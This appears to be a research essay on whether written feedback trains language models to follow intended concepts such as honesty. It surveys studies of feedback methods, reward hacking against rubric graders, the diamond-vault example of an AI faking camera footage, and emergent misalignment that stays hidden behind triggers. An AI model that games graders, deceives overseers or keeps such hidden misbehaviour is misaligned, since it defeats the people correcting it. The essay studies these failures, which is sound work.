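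In Mandelkern and Linzen's last thought experiment, Izzy spends his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, with a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to say that Izzy has joined the speech community and can refer to Peano. But Izzy still has a human brain, and he wants to get out. The case shows that someone can refer to things without contact with the world, but it doesn't show how much our confidence that Izzy can do so depends on his being human.

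Text makes up for some of the differences. It preserves many of the corrections people have given one another, including arguments about whether a misleading silence is a lie. It also preserves some of the structure of what people perceive. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which GPT-3, a language model trained only on text, was given some colour names paired with the numerical codes that computers use for colours. It could then give suitable codes for other colour names. In a similar test with directions such as left and north, it generalised even to rotated grids.

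Images link words like "red", "chair" and "smile" to visual examples. However, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for reference. For instance, the model CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, but this only connects one set of vectors to another. Images help least with words for values, because an honest answer and a dishonest one can look identical on the page.

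Suppose two possible meanings of "honest" give different verdicts in one conversation in a thousand, and somebody points out the difference whenever it comes up. The probability that it never comes up in n conversations is 0.999ⁿ, which is 37% for 1,000 conversations and less than 1% for 5,000. A model's training text could contain far more discussions of honesty than anyone hears in a lifetime, so a model may get more of this kind of correction than a person does. But if the two meanings differ only in situations that nobody has encountered or described, the difference will never come up, however many conversations there are.

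In those situations people rely on what they share besides language. Two friends who have never discussed a new kind of deception will probably react to it in similar ways, because they have similar bodies and upbringings. A model may apply the word differently to the new case, even if it applied it as they did in every earlier one. The parity reply is therefore strong for ordinary conversation but weaker for an AI that can do things nobody has seen before.

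### Instructions that rest on a mistaken picture of the world

Sometimes the speaker's own word is the problem. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* describes a hypothetical meeting with an eighteenth-century altruist who is deciding whether to eat meat and asks whether animals have souls. A helpful person could explain that souls are not what matters here and move on to theories of welfare and moral status, but the altruist would probably walk away. The helper could instead answer yes or no, based on what the altruist was really trying to find out, and introduce better concepts if the conversation continues. Either way, the word "soul" does not determine the answer, and the helper also has to know why the altruist asked.

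The post argues that a system learns to represent things only as accurately as its training requires, so it may have only a vague concept of something people care about. If engineers direct the system at that concept, it may behave well for a time. But as the system learns finer distinctions, the concept can develop in several directions, only some of which people would want. The post suggests making the intended target part of the training signal throughout, so that the concept becomes more precise as the system becomes more capable. This requires a good specification of the target from the start.

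One commenter thought that language models had largely overcome the difficulty. Because a model learns to predict what people will write, its picture of the world includes what they mean by "soul", just as it includes what they mean by "vampire" or "unicorn", whether or not such things exist. The commenter conceded that the result depends heavily on the prompt and that stray text in the context could distort it. It might therefore be worth also finding the relevant concepts inside the network, to check that the model is still using them.

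Others questioned whether modern concepts are as sound as the post assumes. One reader considered "moral patienthood" about as confused as "soul", arguing that if people really care about suffering, and suffering depends on conscious experience, then somebody has to explain what conscious experience is. The optimistic commenter replied that major upheavals in science have become rarer, which suggests that the present picture of the world fits fairly well. The reader answered that physicists were also very satisfied with their picture in the late nineteenth century, just before relativity and quantum theory.

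The commenter seems right about the altruist's question. A current model could recognise it as a question about whether animals' suffering matters, because generations of later writers have discussed how one concern grew out of the other. If today's idea of honesty or consent has a flaw, people may not have discussed it yet, and a model would then have to work out for itself what the speaker would have said after a century of argument.

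## How feedback in words changes a model

Even if a word in a correction refers to the right variable, a model can read it without being changed by it. The correction is lost when the conversation ends unless someone later trains the model. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Each step calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the probability of a piece of text, then shifts the weights to make that text more likely, or less likely if it received a poor score. A comment can therefore influence the weights only by changing which text is used, what comes before it, or what score it gets.

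Researchers have tried all of these, as well as keeping the comment in the prompt without changing the weights. The methods differ in which model has to interpret the comment.

| Method | Which model interprets the comment | What reaches the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | The model that revises the answer, often the one in training | The revised answer, without the comment |
| Conditioning | The model in training | Answers, each paired with the comment it received |
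| Reward modelling | A separate grader | One number per answer |
| Prompting | The model that answers, every time it reads the comment | Nothing |

### Imitating a corrected answer

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) described an early version of rewriting, which the researchers later named imitation learning from language feedback. Their larger study, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. An instruction-following version of GPT-3 summarised each post, and a paid annotator described the summary's most important shortcoming. The same model was then given the post, the summary and the comment, and wrote five revisions. The researchers asked it, in five wordings, whether each revision was an improvement, and kept the one with the highest average probability of a yes. They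 then trained a plain GPT-3 to produce that revision from the post alone, without the comment.

After a model was trained using 5,000 comments, human judges preferred its summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time. The figure was 28.9% for a model trained on the human-written summaries and 22.5% for the instruction-following model without further training. The researchers also trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of summaries. Using it to pick the best of 64 attempts raised the comment-trained model's figure to 50.8%, about level with the human writers. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* that people's comments are more effective and more sample-efficient than demonstrations alone.

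The comments account for only part of the improvement. Judges preferred revisions to the original summaries 59.4% of the time when the model revised without a comment and 63.9% when it had one. Choosing the best of five raised this to 69.1%. The chosen revisions fixed the annotator's main complaint in 57.4% of cases, compared with 30.8% for revisions made without the comment. Many of the texts that the plain GPT-3 learned to imitate therefore probably still had the fault. The method also requires a model that can already follow such comments. When Scheurer and colleagues asked models to delete particular offensive words from a sentence, the largest got it exactly right in more than a third of cases and the smallest in 1% or 2%.

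*Imitation Learning from Language Feedback*, a post about the method, argues that comments in ordinary language provide "natural abstractions that align well with human ontology". If a trainer only chooses between two outputs, an agent can't tell whether the trainer approved of it reaching the goal or running to the right, but the trainer can specify which in a comment.

With rewriting, however, the model is not trained on this explanation. Suppose an annotator comments that a summary misleadingly implies that someone accepted an apology, and a model that reads the comment drops the sentence about the apology. The model being trained gets only the post and the revised summary, so it could learn to be careful about what it implies, to write shorter summaries, or to leave out apologies. Thousands of varied revisions would rule out a rule as narrow as "leave out apologies", but not a rule that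 fits all of them as well as the intended one does.

### Grading each word in hindsight

In 2026, several groups found ways to use comments more precisely. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) have the model reassess its first answer instead of writing a new one. In their example, the model writes a short program that lists the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." With this comment in the prompt, the model recalculates how likely each word of its old program would have been. Each word (strictly, each token) then gets the value

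A = log [ P(word | question, comment, earlier words) / P(word | question, earlier words) ]

Training makes words with positive values more likely and words with negative values less likely. Suppose the comment lowers the probability of the "+ 1" that brings n into the list from 0.8 to 0.1. Its value is log(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1, while words that the comment doesn't affect get values near zero. GRPO, a common method for training on scalar feedback, gives every word in an answer the same value, which is the answer's reward minus the average reward of several attempts. If all the attempts fail, that value is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

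On a set of competitive programming problems, the new method reached 48.8% accuracy and GRPO reached 41.2%. The new method matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers, and its advantage grew with the size of the model. In this test, software produced the feedback, such as a message that a certain line divides by zero.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) applies the same method to users' next messages in real conversations. For example, a user who asked for a yes or no and got a whole sentence may point out that one word was enough. After training on 14,000 conversations, the score of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, rose from 37.9 to 46.1 on a general test of its answers but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard maths and coding prompts. The larger Qwen3-8B improved on every test. The paper also proves that, under idealised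 assumptions, the method maximises the reward function the user has in mind. Those assumptions cover how users respond and how the model uses their responses, so the proof assumes much of what premises 2 and 3 assert.

The content of the comment matters a good deal. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) found that critiques following a model's reasoning step by step beat a reference solution by 5.27 percentage points and a right-or-wrong reward by 16.11. The critiques changed the model's probabilities mainly where its reasoning had gone wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in methods of this kind. An update may lower the reward, and judging one word at a time can miss the delayed consequences of an early decision.

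In this version of rewriting, the same model interprets the comment and learns from it. If it misinterprets "honest", it learns the misinterpretation. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds an outside check. The model writes a second answer after reading a critique, and training makes that answer more likely as a first response only to the extent that it scores better than the average first attempt. On logic puzzles about who is lying, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 5.8% to 80.2%, whereas training on rewards alone reached 37.3%. The method did worse when the researchers replaced the critiques with statements of whether the answer was correct, which shows that the critiques' other content helped.

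### Learning which answers earn which comments

Conditioning keeps the comment next to the answer during training. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) used it in a method called ALT to make GPT-2 less toxic. The researchers scored the model's texts with a Google program and sorted them into five groups, from "very toxic" to "nontoxic". They trained the model to produce each text with its label in front. Then they put "nontoxic" in front of new prompts, labelled the results, and trained again.

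These labels carry no more information about a text than its group number would. An earlier method, Quark, also used five such groups but marked them with invented symbols. The researchers sampled 25 texts per prompt and averaged the highest toxicity score from each prompt. The average was 0.148 with Quark's symbols, 0.082 with words, and 0.218 with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. On summaries, GPT-4 preferred ALT to PPO in half of its comparisons and Quark to PPO in only 36%, although ALT used less than a fifth as many training prompts as PPO. The most likely explanation is that "nontoxic" and "excellent" were already connected to something useful inside the model. This is good evidence for premise 2, at least for fairly coarse concepts.

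ALT failed with free-form comments. When GPT-3.5 wrote whatever it liked about each summary, it sometimes contradicted itself, and the trained model did no better than the one the researchers had started with. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, succeeded with such comments. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on its own answers to maths problems, good and bad, each preceded by a comment from GPT-5-nano. They call the result a feedback-conditional policy. If training works perfectly, then

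P(answer | problem, comment) ∝ P₀(answer | problem) × P(comment | problem, answer)

where P₀ is the original model and the last factor is how likely the commenter is to make that comment about that answer. Suppose the original model gives a short correct solution 10% of the time, a long correct one 50% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time. The commenter says "correct and concise" about 80% of the short correct solutions, 10% of the long ones and none of the wrong ones. With that comment in the prompt, the share of short correct solutions rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.05), or 62%, and the wrong ones disappear. But if the commenter also praised one wrong solution in ten in this way, 24% of the answers would be wrong, because the model learns when the commenter uses the phrase.

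This training alone raised the average score on five maths tests from 27.0% to 28.8%, slightly below the 30.4% reached by training only on correct answers. In a further stage, the model wrote answers with favourable comments in its prompt, received new comments on those answers, and trained on the new pairs. It then scored 38.7%, about the same as GRPO's 38.4%.

Before that stage, Luo and colleagues tested whether the model responded to what the comments said. On one maths test, it scored 68.5% with praise in its prompt and 17.1% with a comment that called the answer incoherent. The original model had scored 63.8% with no comment. The model had learned to match its answers to the comments, though praise had a much smaller effect than criticism.

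Comments about length caused trouble in the further stage. Answers to requests for concision tended to be short and to be praised as concise. Training on them probably made the model associate "concise" with even shorter answers, and the answers kept shrinking until the researchers removed comments about length. The effect of the word "concise" changed during training, although the model had understood it well enough at the start.

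A related method trains the model to predict the comment an answer will receive. When Song and colleagues added this to ordinary training on rewards, accuracy on the logic puzzles rose to 88.0%. When Luo and colleagues trained a model this way on brief comments, without rewards, its average maths score fell to 9.1%. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, orders such methods by how much of a comment they preserve. It notes that methods that preserve the whole comment risk teaching the model to follow comments even when they are wrong.

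### A grader between the comment and the model

In reward modelling, developers train a grader to judge outputs as people would, then use its scores to train the model. People's written comments can improve the grader. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains a grader to write critiques similar to human ones, instead of only matching human verdicts. Good human critiques were expensive, and the automatic method for comparing the grader's critiques with them was right only 85.71% of the time. *EnGRICH* (2026) turns human critiques into reusable criteria and applies them to examples that have only a verdict. This improved results across seven tests of reward models.

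Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied how much expert time written feedback can save. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments. Stronger Claude models stood in for human experts and gave each output a detailed critique and a score out of 100. Training directly on about 100,000 of these scores raised the average by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The researchers then tried to achieve the same gains with a grader that was based on the model in training and learned from far fewer critiques.

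| How the grader learned | Share of the gain, Qwen3-8B | Share of the gain, Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's instructions only | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics written from the critiques | up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer expert samples | about 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on fewer critiques | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on more critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

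A rubric is a list of criteria with instructions for scoring them. A strong model wrote each rubric after reading ten outputs and the expert's and the grader's judgements of them. The researchers generated several rubrics, kept the three that agreed best with the expert, and began training. Every 50 steps, the expert scored 100 new outputs. If the expert's average score had fallen significantly, the model was over-optimizing, so the researchers stopped training and the expert wrote new critiques for a new rubric. These checks were necessary because over-optimization was hard to reverse, but the checks and the search for good rubrics used up most of the expert's time. New rubrics after the first update hardly helped.

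Fine-tuning changed the grader's weights and made it more robust, so the researchers updated it at fixed intervals instead of waiting for the expert's score to fall. A grader trained only on the expert's scores led to over-optimization within 200 steps of each update, even with as many samples as the best version. Training on the critiques alone worked as well as training on both critiques and scores.

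This is strong evidence that words convey a judgement better than numbers do, at least to a grader. But the model that writes the stories still receives only a number. The evidence also comes from just two tasks, with one or two runs of each method, and a language model is probably more consistent than a group of human experts. For Haiku 4.5, rubrics did no better than the expert's original instructions, which suggests that a more capable grader needs less explanation.

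### Over-optimization against written criteria

Written criteria do not prevent over-optimization. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the grader's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

where the bias might be a preference for long or confident answers. A model can raise its score through either of the first two terms. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) attributes the problem partly to the fact that the grader's standard stays fixed while the model keeps adapting to it, and proposes varying the rubric during training.

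In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric, and had GPT-4o-mini decide which criteria an answer met. Every 25 steps, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%.

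The weak and the strong grader made the same kinds of mistake in almost the same proportions. In a third of the wrongly credited cases, the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In a fifth, it was merely on the right topic. In about 8%, the grader accepted a related but different concept ("concept substitution"). The rubric was worded the same for everyone, so these errors came from how the graders applied it.

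Training with a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, did not solve the whole problem. Strong judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained model, but those without rubrics preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most of the criteria checked whether an answer mentioned something, and few penalised it for saying too much.

### Comments that stay in the prompt

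Prompting is the closest of the four methods to Ngo's alien A, which obeys any command it understands. The model uses everything it knows to interpret the comment again for each task, and anyone can read or delete the comment later. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) uses a second model to give an agent comments while it works. Training changes the adviser based on whether the agent succeeds, and leaves the agent's weights unchanged. It therefore favors effective comments, which may not always be true.

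A comment's effect usually ends when the comment is no longer in the model's context. Song and colleagues trained a model to do well in conversations that included critiques, without training it to give the improved answer on the first attempt. It got 35.2% of the logic puzzles right on its first answer, no better than after training without critiques (37.3%). An exception was a puzzle about grids of ones and zeros, where the accuracy of first answers rose from 12.5% to 95.0%. Ye and Benton also tried rewriting the model's instructions in response to the expert's critiques, without changing its weights. This achieved none of the possible gain for Qwen3-8B and a quarter of it for Haiku 4.5.

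### What a better score measures

Comments make training more efficient, sometimes by a large factor. This was one of the main arguments for language over scalar feedback, and there is now good evidence for it. Part of the advantage comes from information that a number leaves out, such as where an answer went wrong. The comparison between ALT and Quark suggests that the rest comes from what the model has already learned about the meanings of words.

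The scores are weaker evidence of which concept a model has learned. Where a program can check the answers, as in maths and coding, a higher score means the model has improved at the task, but the task involves no concept like honesty or happiness. Where such concepts matter more, as in dialogue or storytelling, the score is usually another model's judgement. Suppose that sorting summaries by "honest" and by "says nothing that a fact-checker would mark as false" gives the same result for 98 of every 100. A model that had learned the second concept would score 98% on a perfect test of honesty, and 100% if the evaluator checked only facts.

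Results on unfamiliar tasks are better evidence. When Abadal Lloret and colleagues gave the trained GPT-2 story prompts of a kind it had not trained on, its toxicity score was 0.113, compared with 0.572 before training. The model had learned something more general than how to complete the training prompts. But the same Google program did the scoring both times, so a model that had learned to avoid whatever the program detects would also have scored low.

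To compare what a model understands with what training does to it, Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the trained model's prompt, let it answer, and measured how much likelier those answers were with the rubric than without it. This difference should shrink if training is teaching the model to meet the criteria unprompted. Under the weak grader, it stopped shrinking partway through training, at about the time scores from the three stronger judges stopped improving. The training score kept rising almost to the end. This suggests that training kept rewarding the model for the grader's mistakes even though the model could still interpret the criteria better than the grader could.

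## Whether training teaches the concept or the evaluator's judgement

An evaluator's mistakes would do little harm if the model learned the concept behind her verdicts and ignored the rest. Premise 3 requires something similar, that feedback about honesty change how the AI acts with respect to honesty itself rather than something correlated with it. The evaluator's judgement is always one such correlate, because every verdict comes from an evaluator. A model can therefore fit her verdicts either by learning what honesty is (a concept-follower) or by learning what she will call honest (an evaluator-predictor).

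### Two reporters with the same answers

Demski stated the objection in the discussion beneath his list of variations on *The Pointers Problem*, replying to a reader who doubted that wireheading was relevant to AI systems that never come to care about reward. He answered that wireheading is one example of a much more general failure, in which a learner equates the truth too literally with the process that generates the feedback. Most training methods evaluate only a model's outputs. If a model that follows the intended concept and a model that predicts the evaluator's judgement give the same outputs during training, no such method can tell them apart, although they may act very differently later. Feedback also cannot weaken a part of the model that predicts feedback, because that part is good at earning approval.

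*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, made the objection more precise. In its example, an AI protects a diamond by operating a vault full of machinery too complicated for its owners to follow. The AI's predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the AI picks a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. A sequence that ends with a fake diamond, or with a false picture on the camera, may look as good as one that stops a thief. But the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere, or it could not forecast the picture correctly. The owners therefore add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal states to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

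Two different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator looks up the diamond's location and reports whether it is in the vault or in a robber's bag. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the list of actions, and reports that belief.

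| What happens | What a person concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | It is there | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | It is gone | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and fakes the camera picture | It is there | "No" | "Yes" |

Training covers only cases like those in the top two rows, but the owners need the reporter for cases like the one in the bottom row. Everyone in this example understands what "diamond" and "pedestal" mean, and the questions and answers are in plain English. The reporter can still be a human simulator, so premises 1 and 2 can hold while premise 3 fails.

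Christiano and colleagues considered ways to favour the translator, such as penalising slow computation, because a simulator has to redo a person's reasoning about the video. But if the predictor is vastly larger than a person's model of the world, simulating the person may take much less computation than translating the predictor. With a powerful AI and little time to prepare, they would train many reporters in different ways and treat an action as suspect if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that does well in training and fails later is probably imitating people, so it would miss tampering that people would miss. A single alarm therefore deserves more trust than the majority's reports that nothing is wrong. This reasoning no longer holds if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing.

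### What four mistakes are worth

If people never make a mistake in training, the two reporters get the same score, and it is unclear which one training will find. Any mistake favours the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake.

Suppose an evaluator judges 200 summaries honest or dishonest and gets four of them wrong, each time because she trusts confident writing. An evaluator-predictor foresees every verdict, mistakes included, and so gives the whole set a probability of 1. A concept-follower foresees the 196 correct verdicts and can only treat the others as noise, at a rate of 2%. The probability it gives to the same verdicts is

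0.98¹⁹⁶ × 0.02⁴ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁹

or about 3 in a billion. This is also the likelihood ratio between the two, by which Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds. The table starts from prior odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the concept and sets the noise rate to the share of mistakes.

| Mistakes in 200 verdicts | Likelihood ratio | Odds after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 to 1 for the concept |
| 1 | 0.0018 | 60 to 1 for the evaluator |
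| 2 | 0.000014 | 8,100 to 1 for the evaluator |
| 4 | 0.000000003 | 36 million to 1 for the evaluator |

A ratio of 3 in a billion is worth about 28 bits. In the earlier illustration, "what people approve of" beat "what people value" because it took 5 fewer bits to specify. With four foreseeable mistakes, it could take 28 more bits than "what people value" and still tie. Memorising the exceptions would hardly help the concept-follower, because there are nearly 65 million ways to choose 4 verdicts out of 200, so specifying the right one takes about 26 bits. Collecting more feedback of the same quality makes the problem worse, since with 400 verdicts and eight mistakes the ratio is squared.

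The result depends on the mistakes being predictable. If they were random slips, the evaluator-predictor would have to treat them as noise too, and the prior odds would not change. Real mistakes are partly predictable. Suppose an evaluator-predictor predicts that she misjudges one in five of the 20 most confident summaries and none of the others, without predicting which ones. It gives her verdicts a probability of 0.2⁴ × 0.8¹⁶, or about 4.5 in 100,000, which is still nearly 15,000 times the concept-follower's. The graders that Mahmoud and colleagues studied seem to have been predictable in this way, since the weak one and the strong one made the same kinds of mistake.

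### The head start of a pretrained concept

Training changes a neural network's weights a little at a time, so a hypothesis that Bayesian updating would eventually favour may never form. Demski's claim that feedback cannot discourage parts that model the feedback includes the condition "if any are formed at any point".

Pretraining favours the concept, because it includes many discussions of honesty and nothing about this evaluator. Once the model bases its answers on the concept it already has, it gets 196 verdicts right, and only the other four can change it further. If training is short, the model may never learn her habits. Christiano and colleagues also found it plausible at first sight that a reporter would answer by translating, since the predictor has already inferred what is going on.

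The same pretraining text also contains many examples of people trusting confident speakers, so a capable model may need only a hint to guess which mistakes an evaluator will make. Long training may then erase the head start, as it seems to have done with the weak grader that Mahmoud and colleagues used.

Human development gives some reason for optimism. The reader who asked Wentworth whether the human reward system specifies its targets so exactly was raising the example of a learner whose feedback is wrong far more than 2% of the time. Parents praise children for convincing lies and scold them for awkward truths, yet many of those children grow up to value honesty even when nobody would find out. Flawed feedback can therefore teach the concept rather than the evaluator's judgement, which a strict reading of the Bayesian calculation would seem to rule out. This doesn't show that it usually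 does, because some children learn only not to get caught. The human result may also depend on innate drives that language models lack.

### Telling a model how to take its feedback

An evaluator can use a comment to warn the model against taking her feedback too literally, which she can't do with a bare score. Demski made this sort of warning central to the research programme he set out in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*. He starts from the view that no feedback should be final. Evaluators should be able to express uncertainty, and the system should be able to reinterpret old feedback when it discovers a systematic bias. People should also be able to give process-level feedback, which judges a way of thinking without spelling out its consequences. For example, they could tell an AI that it is wrong to think of honesty as whatever they judge to be honest. Demski had already conceded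 in *The Pointers Problem* that the intended interpretation would usually predict feedback slightly worse than its rival, and proposed that process-level feedback or a strong prior could compensate.

Expressions of uncertainty do help in the example of the 200 verdicts. If the evaluator says she may have misjudged one in five of the 20 most confident summaries, and all four mistakes are among them, a concept-follower that uses her estimate gives the verdicts a probability of 4.5 in 100,000. An evaluator-predictor that models only where she tends to go wrong gives them the same probability, so the concept-follower keeps its 9-to-1 advantage over that rival. The odds are still about 2,500 to 1 against it when the rival predicts each mistake. The trainers would do better to discard the 20 doubtful verdicts. The other 180 contain no mistakes, so the prior odds would then be unchanged against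 either rival. But this works only for weaknesses the evaluator knows about. If she has never noticed that confident prose impresses her, she will not flag those summaries.

Process-level feedback is meant to cover that case too, though the same problem tends to recur. The evaluator can tell a model to aim at honesty and stop predicting her verdicts, but something has to turn her comment into a change in the weights. If she scores the model on whether it has complied, an evaluator-predictor can learn what she accepts as compliance. When asked, it might say that it cares about honesty itself because it predicts that she will approve of that answer.

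Demski recognised the difficulty. He considers a simple design in which some hypotheses predict data and others, the overseers, predict which of those hypotheses are harmful. People train the overseers with examples, but nobody gives feedback on the overseers themselves, which are as likely to be harmful as the hypotheses they judge. He therefore wants feedback to apply to the whole process, with no top level exempt, and lessons learned at one level to carry over to the others.

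It is unclear how such a system would update its beliefs. The weight of each hypothesis would depend partly on what the other hypotheses imply about it, and even on what it implies about itself. An observation would lower the weight of the hypotheses that predicted it badly, which would then change the weight of any hypotheses they had supported. This seems to conflict with Bayes' rule, under which only the likelihoods matter. One commenter suggested that the AI could keep a log of its thoughts, with a component that reads the log and modifies the system, occasionally including itself. The commenter guessed that a couple of people working part-time could solve the problem in a few years. Demski agreed that the problem might not take years on its own, but doubted that the easy solutions to each of his requirements could be combined. His proposal also assumed that people could already see an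 AI's thoughts, which they can do only imperfectly.

A comment about how to interpret feedback avoids the problem if the model already takes comments as people intend them. The comment then changes the prior before any verdict arrives. But in the example with four foreseeable mistakes and no flags, the prior would have to favour the concept by more than 300 million to 1.

### The same answers under a different instruction

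Words can also make a flaw in the training data less surprising. Two groups tested this in 2025 and called it inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used Spanish and capitals for unrelated requests too. The researchers next trained a new model on the same answers, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every example, and removed the instruction after training. This model almost never used Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model still often used Spanish but rarely wrote in capitals.

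Their explanation is that the instruction reduces how much training needs to change the model in general. Suppose a model answers in Spanish with probability 0.01 without the instruction and 0.99 with it. Each training example increases the model's preference for Spanish in proportion to the difference between that probability and 1, which is initially 0.99 without the instruction and 0.01 with it.

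This also worked for more worrying traits. Models that learn to write insecure code without being asked often become hostile or deceptive in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues almost eliminated the effect by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts. A long instruction that described the insecure code also worked, but a placebo with nearly the same wording and no mention of the errors did not. In another test, they first taught a small model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. Adding "You are Bob" to the training prompts then kept the model from picking up the habit of answering in Spanish about as well as naming the language did. The effect was weaker in a similar test with Alice, who writes in capitals.

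The experiment most like training with a biased evaluator is by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a 3 or a 4, and all others had 2 or less. The test data reversed the pattern, so a model that had learned to reward ambiance would do badly. When the training prompts asked for higher scores for reviews about ambiance, the model recovered most of the accuracy it had lost because of the skewed data. Instructions that named food or shoe size instead of ambiance worked much worse.

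These results are the best evidence for premise 3 so far. In each comparison the answers were the same, but changing the meaning of a sentence beside them changed what the model learned. The results also suggest a remedy for the four mistakes. If the trainers know that their evaluator overrates confident writing, they can ask the model for confident writing during training and leave the request out afterwards. They need to know about the bias, but they don't have to find every verdict it spoiled. Even a loose description may be enough. Tan and colleagues protected a model against a hidden trigger phrase by mentioning only "an unusual token". But exact wording can matter for no obvious reason. When Wichers and colleagues tried to stop a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place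 of "Behave".

Later work shows that the unwanted behaviour may be hidden instead of gone. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with insecure code and the "malicious, evil" instruction, then tested the model with harmless instructions that had not appeared in training. The instruction "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought out misaligned answers, but it had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

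In another of their tests, the training data contained a few answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, and the inoculating instruction was to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format of those answers. After inoculation, it almost never did so without an instruction, but it nearly always did when given the training instruction again, and often did when told never to adopt unexpected characters. A different inoculating instruction caused much less trouble, so the size of the effect is hard to predict.

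An instruction and its opposite can both trigger the behaviour, which weakens the argument from language. The model had learned to respond to certain words, largely regardless of what they meant together. The effect was smaller when the model learned from its own answers. GPT-4.1, trained this way to give wrong answers to trivia questions, showed no misalignment under harmless or opposite instructions. Under the exact training instruction, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when it had learned from another model's answers. Training on written-out reasoning also reduced the effect without removing it. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its production models, where both of these conditions probably apply.

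### Continuing a prompt and obeying it

The inoculated models treated an instruction as a clue to what sort of text comes next. Wentworth argued in 2024 that a base model, which has learned only to predict text, can't treat an instruction as anything else. He was answering Oleg Trott's *Alignment* (2024), which proposed that a superhuman language model needs only a prompt telling it to do what a particular person, after careful thought, would have wanted. The proposal involves no rewards that the model could manipulate, and Trott expected a smarter model to understand the request better.

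Wentworth replied that such a model outputs whatever would probably follow the prompt if it appeared on the internet. His example is a document titled "Notes From a Prompt Factory". On the internet, a text with that title is fiction, so a good predictor writes fiction, and a better one does so more reliably. A request for the blueprints of a working fusion power plant would get blueprints that are wrong or made up, because nobody can yet write real ones, and a working design would be a bad prediction. Trott objected that one could dismiss human goals in the same way by calling people clumps of molecules. Wentworth answered that an accurate simulation of the molecules in someone picking an apple would still show a person picking an apple, whereas an accurate prediction of what follows the title does not contain real notes from a prompt factory. He accepted that prompting usually works where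 the internet is mostly right, as with the proof that there are infinitely many primes.

This is a strong argument about base models, and it undercuts the idea that better understanding alone leads to obedience. It applies less directly to the assistants people use, because their developers have trained them further. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* argues that pretraining gives a model many personas, or bundles of traits that occur together in text, and that later training strengthens one that is mostly a recombination of these. If that persona follows instructions, a model that predicts what it would do next will also follow the instruction. A commenter on the article thought this account was becoming outdated, because current models spend much of their training on tasks where they see the results of their own actions, which pushes them away from pure prediction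 and towards a stable character.

Training on results also removes the limit in the fusion example. A model that is rewarded when its program runs gets no reward for the broken program that an average author would have posted. For honesty or kindness, though, there is seldom a result to check other than somebody's opinion. Wentworth's argument then applies to the evaluator instead of the internet's authors, because the model produces what would probably earn a good verdict, whether or not it is what the evaluator asked for.

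### Marking what is true and what someone wrote

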